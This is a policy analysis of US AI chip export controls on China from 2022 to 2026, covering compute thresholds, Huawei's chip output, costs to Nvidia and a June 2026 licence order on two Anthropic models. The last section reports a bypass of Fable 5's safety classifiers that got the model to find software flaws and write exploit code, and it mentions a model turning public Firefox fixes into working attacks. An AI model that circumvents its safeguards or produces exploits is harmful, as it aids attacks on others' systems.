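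Reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good answers, also took little compute at first. It added about 5% to V3's chip-hours, and the resulting model, R1, solved 79.8% of the same contest's problems, compared with 39.2% for V3. Z.ai improved its own model this way in the summer of 2026. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new version has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stages after the main run. These stages are taking more compute as developers rely on them more. For V3.2, DeepSeek reported spending more than 10% of the main run's cost on them.

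Finally, a developer can spend more computation when the model answers. V3 uses roughly 74 billion operations for each token it writes, so a 500-token reply takes 3.7 × 10^13 operations. If the model first reasons for 20,000 tokens, the total is about 40 times as high, and the answer may be much better although training compute hasn't changed. This weakens thresholds on training compute, but it makes chips more valuable because every hard question requires the extra computation. Extra computation doesn't always help, though. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading American model until step 11 and then stalled.

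### How much AI China can run

The limits seem to have restricted the quantity of AI in China more than its quality. The US Commerce Department had expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. At a TPP of roughly 12,000 each, those chips would have the combined TPP of about 455,000 H100s.

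A shortage of memory may have kept the actual number of chips lower. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that CXMT, China's main maker of working memory, could produce about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so that would supply about 250,000 chips, in addition to any Huawei could make with stockpiled memory. If the estimate is right, the December 2024 limit on memory restricted Chinese chip production more than any limit on finished processors did.

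In December 2025, Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 licences, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected Huawei's 2026 output to provide about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, down from 5% in 2025, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, but also American chips from companies such as Google and AMD.

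The difference in total computing power is smaller than the difference in annual output, because China imported chips for years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's known AI supercomputers and China 15%. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2026 index that gives the two countries about 90% between them, which is consistent with this. On these figures, China already had a fifth of America's total, twice what Moolenaar proposed to allow. However, the 2025 survey covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing, and Chinese companies had good reason not to publicise their clusters.

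If China had to rely on its own chip factories, its computing power would quickly fall relative to America's. For example, if America had 75 units and added 75 more while China had 15 and added 3, China's total would drop from 20% of America's to 12%.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the controls created a 23.6-fold gap in per-chip performance between restricted and unrestricted chips, and that the decision to allow better chips could shrink it to 3.54-fold. That 6.7-fold reduction matches the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's, so the change described is probably the move from the H20 to the H200. The paper also finds that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, the old gap would return in about four years if the limit stayed at the H200's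 level. Memory bandwidth has doubled only about every 3.3 years, so a fixed limit on it would become strict much more slowly.

Chinese companies behaved as if they were short of chips. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped letting developers buy more credit for its service because it didn't have enough servers. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's work on Qwen, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of the team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. The licence applications for 3.4 million American chips also suggest a shortage, even if some were duplicates or came from fronts for smugglers. The total was more than five times the number of 910C chips Huawei planned to make in a year.

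By 2026, however, American rules were only part of the reason for the shortage. BIS had approved 879,000 chips by May, but Beijing kept most of them out. If the approved chips all scored like an H200, they would provide nearly twice the computing power of Huawei's planned 600,000 chips.

Chinese developers have partly made up for the chip shortage by making their models cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt at AISI's simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest of these models on the test. Prices include profits and discounts, so they are an imperfect guide to how much computing each model needs. But if even part of the 70-fold difference between Claude and DeepSeek reflects efficiency, counting chips understates how much AI China can run.

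### Military uses

The claim that chip thresholds held back military AI has the least evidence. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that it rests on the mistaken belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into it. They point out that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. The Ukrainian models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and drones that is about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. They also describe Zhousidun, a data set of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers.

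Training such a model takes very little computation. A typical small image detector uses about 30 billion operations to process a picture, and about three times that when it is also learning from it. Training on 10,000 pictures, 300 times each, takes

90 × 10^9 × 10,000 × 300 = 2.7 × 10^17 operations

An RTX 4090 running at 50 trillion operations a second would finish in an hour and a half. The total compute is about 1/370,000 of the Treasury's lowest limit. At its published speed, the most powerful Jetson Orin has a TPP of about 1,100, which is also below the lowest limit in the October 2023 rule. No government could lower its thresholds far enough to cover this work without controlling ordinary laptops. The destroyer example suggests that the scarce input is data, which chip controls don't restrict.

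The usual reply is that better methods help everyone, so whoever has more computing power stays ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that when a method halves the computation a task needs, more actors can do the task, but those with the most chips can use the same method to do something nobody has done before. They will usually discover new dangerous capabilities first and have some time to prepare before others catch up.

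The reply is convincing for contests in which each side's success depends on the other's, and cybersecurity is the clearest case. If American defenders have the better model, they can find and fix a flaw before a Chinese model finds it, so even a lead of a few months is useful, but only if they act in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

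But recognising a destroyer's radar doesn't get harder when an American company trains a larger model, so once a small model does it well enough, a lead in general AI makes little difference. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a gaming card matched the best models from a year or less earlier, so cheap hardware can do a growing number of military jobs.

Many uses fall between these two cases. BIS's original list included planning operations, for which an army might want the best language model available. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the Chinese arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek, and that researchers in Xi'an claimed their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. These claims come from people with something to sell, but they suggest that the Chinese armed forces can get a strong model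 by downloading one, and need only enough chips to run it. The comparisons of AI models have no bearing on simulating nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles.

### Is compute still a useful proxy?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the best early case for using training compute as the measure. It is correlated with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can partly check it. They concluded that it was the best available way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but too crude to decide by itself what a developer must do.

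In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Many small models already outperformed much larger ones from a year or two earlier because of better data and further training. Hooker expected fixed thresholds to fail and recommended adjusting them as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

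Hooker was right about fixed compute limits. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that training compute for leading models had grown 350-million-fold in 13 years. A fixed limit therefore soon covers many ordinary models, while better methods and distillation let capable ones stay below it. The US Treasury, for example, proposed dropping its compute limits after less than two years. Ansari adds that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' self-reported figures.

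Heim and Koessler's narrower claim has held up better. The EU still uses 10^25 operations to decide which models come under closer supervision, and California adopted 10^26 in 2025 for a law that requires developers to publish their safety plans. A mistake in such a filter means some paperwork for a company. The American rules on investment and model weights used similar numbers to define what was forbidden, so a mistake there means a lost deal or a dangerous export. Training compute wasn't a good enough proxy for capability to justify those prohibitions, and neither side of the 2024 debate had said it was.

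Gupta and Reddie also object that Washington never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so no evidence could settle where a limit should be. This objection doesn't depend on how well compute predicts ability. When the government decided to allow H200 sales to China, the argument was about industry and diplomacy, not about what a buyer could do with the chips. Gupta and Reddie propose to define AI weaponization by what a system can do or what somebody intends to do with it, and to test for that with regularly updated benchmarks. Evidence could then prove officials wrong, which was never possible with the 4,800 limit. The approach would be hard to use for chips, because a chip has no abilities until somebody trains or runs a model on it.

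### China without the controls

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without US chip restrictions. Comparing China before and after the controls doesn't isolate their effect, because BIS introduced them in October 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later. Almost everything about the industry changed at the same time, including how much companies were willing to spend on chips.

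Despite the controls, Chinese companies had stockpiles of chips, and some rented chips abroad. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle estimate is almost as many chips as Huawei was expected to make in 2025. A Chinese model's lag therefore reflects controls that companies were evading. The controls may also have pushed developers to work harder on efficiency. If so, some of the methods that narrowed the lag would have come later without the controls.

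American companies offer a partial comparison, because they can buy any chip they can afford. On 3 December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leaders by Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's lag must come from things other than chip limits, such as talent, priorities and decisions about which models to publish, and some of Moonshot's lag could have the same causes. The comparison is also limited because Chinese companies and Amazon may both have better models that they haven't published.

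Researchers got something closer to an experiment when the United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and then promised in July to allow them again. But three months is too short to affect a model that takes longer to plan and train, especially when buyers had been stockpiling chips. The effect on the number of chips is easier to trace. When BIS refuses a licence for 10,000 chips, the buyer has 10,000 fewer unless it finds them elsewhere, and researchers can look for those replacements. To estimate the effect on a model, they also have to assume what the buyer would have done with the chips.

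## Costs to industry and to adoption at home, 2022 to 2026

Critics of low thresholds argue that chip limits can shrink the lead the government wants to protect. In their account, an American company loses sales in China, so it has less money for research. It also makes fewer chips, which raises its cost per chip and gives programmers less reason to write software for them. A Chinese rival takes the lost sales, improves its own chips and eventually competes in other countries. The evidence is strongest for the lost sales, but a company can lose a lot of sales without the other effects following.

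### Suppliers that lost a Chinese customer

The most careful early study is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts. It examines what happened to American suppliers after BIS put one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list. It compares each supplier with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, from three years before the listing to three years after.

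The study's share-price analysis covers 250 events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers. In the 20 days after a listing, the supplier's shares fell by 2.5% more than general market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value. Multiplying that by 156 gives the study's best-known figure, a total loss of about $130 billion. This is a one-off fall in investors' valuation of the companies, not an annual loss of sales.

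| Outcome | Change at affected suppliers |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average |
| Employment | Down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Bank lending | Smaller term loans, higher interest rates, shorter terms |

The suppliers did not replace the lost customers within three years, either at home or in friendly countries. They also became wary of Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, ending 50% to 75% more of those relationships than comparable companies did and starting 60% to 68% fewer new ones in China. Some of the lost sales were presumably harmless, and no rule prohibited them, so they are false positives that don't appear in any licence record.

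The study is less informative about thresholds, because BIS's lists name customers while a threshold covers products, and because the company accounts end in 2022, a few months after the first AI chip limits began. The tests on those accounts also omit research spending, the next step in the critics' argument. Repeating the study for a threshold would be difficult, because a chip limit affects a handful of very unusual companies and there are no similar ones to compare them with.

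### Nvidia's losses and growth

When the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of the chips that quarter (Nvidia, 2025). It took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supplier orders it no longer needed. It also said that it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. AMD estimated that the same restrictions would reduce its 2025 revenue by about $1.5 billion.

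These large sums hardly show in Nvidia's annual results because the company was growing so fast. The H20 charge was 2% of revenue in the year Nvidia recorded it. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's revenue rose from $60.9 billion in the year to January 2024 to $130.5 billion the next year and $215.9 billion the year after. In the quarter to October 2026, it was $115.8 billion, nearly twice the revenue for the year to January 2024.

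The next table combines the annual China figure from *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (The Energy Mag, 2026) with the half-yearly accounts filed by Nvidia (2026).

| Half-year ending | Total revenue | From customers based in China | China's share | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $90.8bn | $13.6bn | 15% | $8.3bn |
| January 2026 | $125.1bn | $6.1bn | 5% | About $10bn |
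| July 2026 | $177.8bn | $12.4bn | 7% | $13.4bn |

The China column is a poor measure of what Nvidia sells in China. Nvidia assigns revenue by the location of the direct customer's headquarters, so sales to a server maker such as Lenovo, which is based in Hong Kong, would be included even if the servers went to Texas. Nvidia adopted this method in late 2025. Revenue from China for the half-year to July 2025 was $13.6 billion under the new method, compared with about $8.3 billion under the old one. The H200 doesn't explain the rise in 2026, since shipments of that generation to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July.

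Nvidia's sales without the limits can only be estimated. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said in 2025 that China could be a $50 billion market, but he was campaigning against the limits. The Energy Mag reports that the top revenue goal in Nvidia's executive pay plan for the year to January 2026 dropped automatically from $190 billion to $160 billion after the H20 restrictions. The company thus allowed for up to $30 billion in lost revenue, and then beat the original goal by $26 billion.

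Industry-wide estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. In 2019 ITIF, a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, forecast that controls on emerging technologies could cost American firms between $14.1 billion and $56.3 billion in exports over five years. The range is wide because ITIF assumed export declines of 5%, 10% or 20%. In November 2025 ITIF estimated that a complete break with China would cost American chip companies $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut their research spending by $14 billion. A complete break goes well beyond any threshold BIS has set. The research cut is 18% of the lost sales, close to the average share of sales that the industry spends on research, so ITIF appears to have assumed that research spending falls in proportion to sales.

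### Did research spending fall?

Nvidia's research spending in the first half of 2026 was 62% higher than a year earlier, although its revenue from customers based in China had fallen. In the same six months it spent $39.8 billion buying back its own shares, about three times what it spent on research. The company was not short of money for research, and an extra billion dollars from China would probably have gone mostly to shareholders.

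Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking tools, is a better test because it was growing slowly. China's share of its revenue fell from 37% to 30% in the year to October 2025, but its research spending still rose by about 10%. However, a company can protect its research for a year or two in the hope that sales will recover. This would have been harder for the suppliers that the New York Fed studied, whose profits fell by a quarter and whose loans became more expensive. The second step of the critics' argument may well hold for ordinary suppliers, although the evidence from the company that complained most is against it.

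The effect on Nvidia's scale is harder to judge. Nvidia increased its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity from $119 billion to $279 billion in three months of 2026, so it isn't losing economies of scale in production. It could still lose some of its advantage in software. Much of Nvidia's strength comes from CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. When DeepSeek released an experimental version of V3.2 in September 2025, Huawei and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon had software ready to run it on their own chips the same day. As more Chinese engineers learn to work without CUDA, leaving Nvidia becomes a little easier for other customers, though this wouldn't show in Nvidia's accounts for years.

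### Chinese chipmakers in Nvidia's place

Chinese companies have gained market share at home. The research firm IDC estimated their share of AI chips sold in China at about 14% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 41% in 2025. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times its revenue a year earlier. Moore Threads, which BIS had restricted in 2023, raised about $1.1 billion when it sold shares in Shanghai in December 2025, and the price rose more than fivefold on the first day.

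IDC counts every card equally, regardless of its power, so these shares overstate how much of China's computing power comes from Chinese chips. In October 2025, Huang said that Nvidia's share had fallen from 95% to zero. He was describing new sales at that time, while IDC's figure covers a year in which Nvidia sold billions of dollars' worth of H20s before April.

Whether the American limits caused this shift is disputed. China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years before them. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, which it has since added to twice, and announced self-sufficiency targets in 2015. Huawei unveiled its first Ascend AI chips in October 2018, four years before the A100 limit and several months before BIS restricted the company. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 and later the H200, Beijing kept most of them from going ahead.

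The case for blaming the limits rests on demand. Subsidies gave China chip designers, but Alibaba and Tencent kept buying from Nvidia for as long as they could. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese firms on BIS's lists lost American suppliers and took on new Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing suppliers in other countries also earned more. The think tank CEPA adds a study that found that controls on dual-use technology from 2007 to 2019 improved innovation by Chinese technology manufacturers. Neither study includes the AI chip thresholds, but both support the idea that a Chinese buyer who can't get the American product will pay a local company to develop a substitute.

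Most likely, Beijing would have promoted Huawei's chips eventually, and the limits let it do so sooner. Blocking Nvidia in 2021 would have left Chinese AI companies with very few chips to use. By 2025 they had spent three years preparing for an American ban, so a Chinese ban hurt them less.

A ban on selling H100s to China gives Huawei customers, but a ban on selling lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. Huawei's share of the Chinese market can therefore grow quickly even while it produces only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. This makes Huawei a much weaker rival than critics of the controls predict, at least until China makes its own chipmaking tools and memory. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its next AI chips would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design.

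### Customers in other countries

American companies can also lose customers whom export controls were never meant to restrict. In 1999 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, and a European manufacturer began advertising satellites free of American parts covered by those rules. Buyers didn't have to wait for an American licence and could launch the satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. Congress loosened the rules about 14 years later.

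Buyers of AI chips have had less choice. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered small numbers of an older Ascend chip in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand without closing a deal.

A threshold on models could drive away friendly customers sooner than one on chips would. A foreign bank that worries about losing access to an American model can download a Chinese one that is a few months behind, and nobody can take it away afterwards. The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models, which cut off even some users in the United States, gave such customers a concrete reason to worry.

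### Chips and memory for buyers at home

When chips are in short supply, a sale to China replaces a sale to another customer, whereas the critics' argument assumes that it adds to total sales. Nvidia told investors in November 2025 that "the clouds are sold out" (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025), meaning that companies renting out AI chips had none to spare, and it was still reporting supply constraints in the summer of 2026. If Nvidia can use the same manufacturing capacity to supply an American customer, losing the Chinese order costs it little or nothing.

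Selling chips to China reduces supply for other buyers more by taking up production capacity than by using up finished chips. Nvidia had to write off much of its H20 stock because few customers outside China wanted a chip that slow at arithmetic, and in 2026 it took another $0.4 billion charge on unsold H200s. But TSMC makes the H200 on a production process closely related to the one for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and both need high-bandwidth memory. Making H200s for China can therefore mean fewer Blackwells a few months later.

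The competition for memory extends to ordinary computers. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which, according to the memory maker Micron, takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as a computer's normal working memory. Suppose that all 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China by May 2026 were H200s. The silicon in their memory could instead have supplied

879,000 × 141 × 3 ÷ 32 ≈ 11.6 million

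computers with 32 gigabytes each, or roughly 4% of the PCs sold worldwide in a year. Nvidia itself said in 2026 that high memory prices were slowing sales of consumer PCs. Exports to China are a small part of the reason, since American data centres buy far more of this memory.

The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers first refusal on advanced AI chips bound for China or any other country under an American arms embargo. Senator Jim Banks proposed it, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Before exporting such a chip, the seller would have had to certify that it had offered the chip to American customers first, had no backlog of their orders, and wasn't giving the foreign buyer a better deal.

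Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others and that the bill would solve a problem that didn't exist. This was hard to square with what it was telling investors about demand. There were better objections:

- In a shortage there is always a backlog, so first refusal amounts to a ban that lifts only when demand weakens. Some supporters may have wanted exactly that, but then Congress could have debated a ban.
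- The right applied to finished chips. An American start-up waiting for Blackwells gains nothing from being offered an H20.
- The buyers best placed to use the right were the largest ones. Press reports named Amazon and Microsoft as supporters of the bill, and both compete for chips with the smaller companies and universities it was supposed to help.

Congress left the right-of-first-refusal provision out of the final defence act in December 2025, after Nvidia lobbied against it and the White House opposed it. A month later BIS put a weaker version into its H200 rule, which requires a promise from the exporter about American orders and factory capacity. The part about capacity addresses the real shortage more directly than first refusal would have. But an American customer who suspects that the promise is false has no right to claim the chips.

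### Ding's argument about diffusion

The case for keeping chips at home is stronger if a country's power depends on how widely it uses a technology. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that it does in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In his account, general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, raise productivity only when thousands of ordinary businesses reorganise around them. He thinks these technologies don't fit the explanation many historians give for the rise of great powers, in which a country dominates new industries by making the key inventions, captures the profits and pulls ahead.

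Ding's main example is the late nineteenth century. Germany led the world in chemistry, the most scientific industry of the day, but the United States became the stronger economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, helped by schools that trained large numbers of competent mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan overtook the United States in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. It didn't, and Ding thinks this is because American businesses adopted computers faster.

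Industry adopts general-purpose technologies slowly. Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882, but electric motors didn't provide half the power in American factories until about 1919. If AI spreads at anything like that pace, delaying China's best model by six months is worth little, and a government should be reluctant to raise its own companies' costs to achieve it. This favours a high threshold that covers a few extremely capable items and exempts mass-market products.

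The same theory can support a low threshold, though. If a country's power comes from widespread use of a technology, an American government that wants to hold China back should worry less about the chips that train one outstanding model and more about those that run ordinary models for millions of businesses, such as the H20. A rule strict enough to slow adoption across China's economy would have to cover such chips and limit their number, and nearly all the use it prevented would be civilian. Ding found that China ranks much better at innovating than at spreading new technology, so its adoption may be slow anyway.

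Ding's theory is also least certain where AI differs from electricity. Unlike generators, which don't design better generators, AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI. If that makes a lead grow by itself, developing the technology first could matter much more than it did for machine tools.

It also isn't clear that exports hold back American adoption. When the Census Bureau asked businesses in 2023 and 2024 why they weren't using AI, most said it didn't apply to their work. More chips would make AI cheaper for them but wouldn't help a plumbing company, for example, find a use for it. Ding's own recommendations are mostly about training and education, which export thresholds can't provide.

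### The cost of compliance

BIS estimates that filling in a licence application takes 29.4 minutes, but this covers only the form. The company must first work out which control list entry applies, find out who owns the customer, check the restricted lists and decide what the customer is likely to do with the product. Most of these costs are fixed, so they fall hardest on small companies. A basic compliance programme costing $300,000 a year (an invented figure, enough for one specialist and some legal advice) would take 3% of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 million. A hundred times that amount would be 0.014% of Nvidia's revenue.

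Licensing delays also cost exporters money. BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in the 2023 fiscal year, and Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications had stalled. A large company can hold the stock while it waits, but a start-up with one foreign order may not be able to pay its staff. It is often cheapest for a small exporter to refuse Chinese customers altogether, which may partly explain why Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers dropped buyers BIS had never listed.

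The rules generally exempt research that a university intends to publish, but a laboratory that works with a company's unpublished chip designs may need a licence before a Chinese doctoral student can join the project. A professor can't be expected to know which case applies, so the university has to employ someone who does. Clear numerical thresholds reduce this cost, but BIS increasingly relies on end-use rules, which raise it.

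### When does a sale widen the lead?

Nvidia's strongest argument for selling to China is that the profits pay for research that keeps America ahead. The argument can be put as a break-even calculation for one chip. The sale widens the lead if the research it adds in America, plus the research it takes away from a Chinese chipmaker, is greater than the benefit to the Chinese buyer. So

share of profit needed for research = (buyer's gain − Huawei's lost research) ÷ Nvidia's extra profit

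Here are the assumptions:

- An H200 sells for $27,000, the reported price. Production costs leave 71.1% of that, which was Nvidia's average margin for the year to January 2026 in Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.
- Nvidia pays the 25% tariff on the full price, because it says that it can't pass the tariff on to customers. Its profit is then $12,400.
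- Without the H200, the buyer would have paid 30% more for the same computing power. The sale saves it $8,100, and it spends all of this on AI research.
- If Huawei loses the order, it loses $35,100 of revenue, of which it would have spent 21% on research, about the proportion it reported for 2024. That comes to $7,400.

| Situation | Nvidia's extra profit | Huawei's lost research | Share needed |
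|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia has spare chips, Huawei is sold out | $12,400 | $0 | 65% |
| Nvidia has spare chips, Huawei loses the order | $12,400 | $7,400 | 6% |
| Nvidia could have sold the chip to an American at the same price | −$6,750 | Either | No share is enough |

Nvidia spent 12% of its gross profit on research that year, far below 65% but above 6%. It spent a smaller share of its additional profit. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its gross profit rose by about $73 billion and its research spending by $5.1 billion, or 7% of the increase. If Nvidia divides further profit the same way, the sale barely passes in the second row.

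The result therefore depends mainly on whether Huawei loses an order. It probably didn't in 2025 and 2026, because Chinese buyers wanted more chips than Huawei could make. If Huawei's output catches up with demand, the case for selling becomes much stronger. If the government spent the $6,750 from the tariff on AI research, the share needed in the first row would fall from 65% to 11%, but the H200 rule doesn't require it to.

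Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the answer. In the second row, if the buyer's alternative cost only 20% more, the sale would widen the lead even if Nvidia spent nothing on research. If it cost 50% more, Nvidia would have to spend 40% of the profit on research. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much more the alternative costs, and the figure differs between buyers who can rent chips in Malaysia and those who can't. The calculation also assumes that a dollar of research is equally productive in both countries, and it leaves out the possibility that the US government will later license the better chip that Nvidia's research produces. It counts only the $8,100 the buyer saved as the buyer's benefit, even if the buyer uses the H200 to help an army pick targets.

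## The June 2026 licence order for two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Officials acted because of what they thought the models could do in a cyberattack. They published no test, score or compute total, so other developers couldn't work out whether their own models might face a similar order. The abandoned control on model weights had a threshold of 10^26 operations, which developers could have compared with their own training compute.

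### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

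On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but did not explain the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

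The order was an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking tools to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. Lutnick's letter applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic in the United States. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

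American citizens could still use the models under the order. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers that night.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, and kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 still needed a licence.

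On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the conditions were that Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

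### The arguments for and against the order

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official also wanted to keep the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). A sensible argument for such a delay is that if a new model finds software flaws faster than older ones did, defenders benefit from time to fix them before attackers can use the model.

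Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. One of them complained of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials told the channel that the bypass had opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos. The presidential adviser David Sacks gave a similar account, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, and denied any link to earlier disputes. (Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a security blacklist.)

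A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

Anthropic published its evidence on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with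 the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

If the government's concern was the ability that Amazon demonstrated, the order fails the Stanford studies' foreign availability test, because a Chinese model could do the same. But officials were presumably also worried about what else the bypass might unlock. Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a small bypass would unlock only those requests. Nobody had found a universal bypass, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities, although Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. Its evidence shows that this bypass did little harm, but a later one could do more.

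Anthropic also objected that no developer can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, and that applying the same standard to everyone would therefore stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but argued that it should do so under a law with a clear and transparent procedure.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department should have asked its own testers before it sent the letter.

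### What users lost

The order cut off customers who had no connection to foreign spies. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian programmers who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That is probably an exaggeration, since Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. Most customers had to use the next-best model for less than three weeks.

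The loss was more serious for organisations that defend computer networks. Moussouris pointed out that defenders, like attackers, need an AI model to find flaws, so an order that denies attackers that ability also denies it to the people who fix the flaws. American organisations on the approved list waited two weeks for Mythos 5. Britain's AISI lost access while testing the models, although the US government needed evidence from such tests to judge them.

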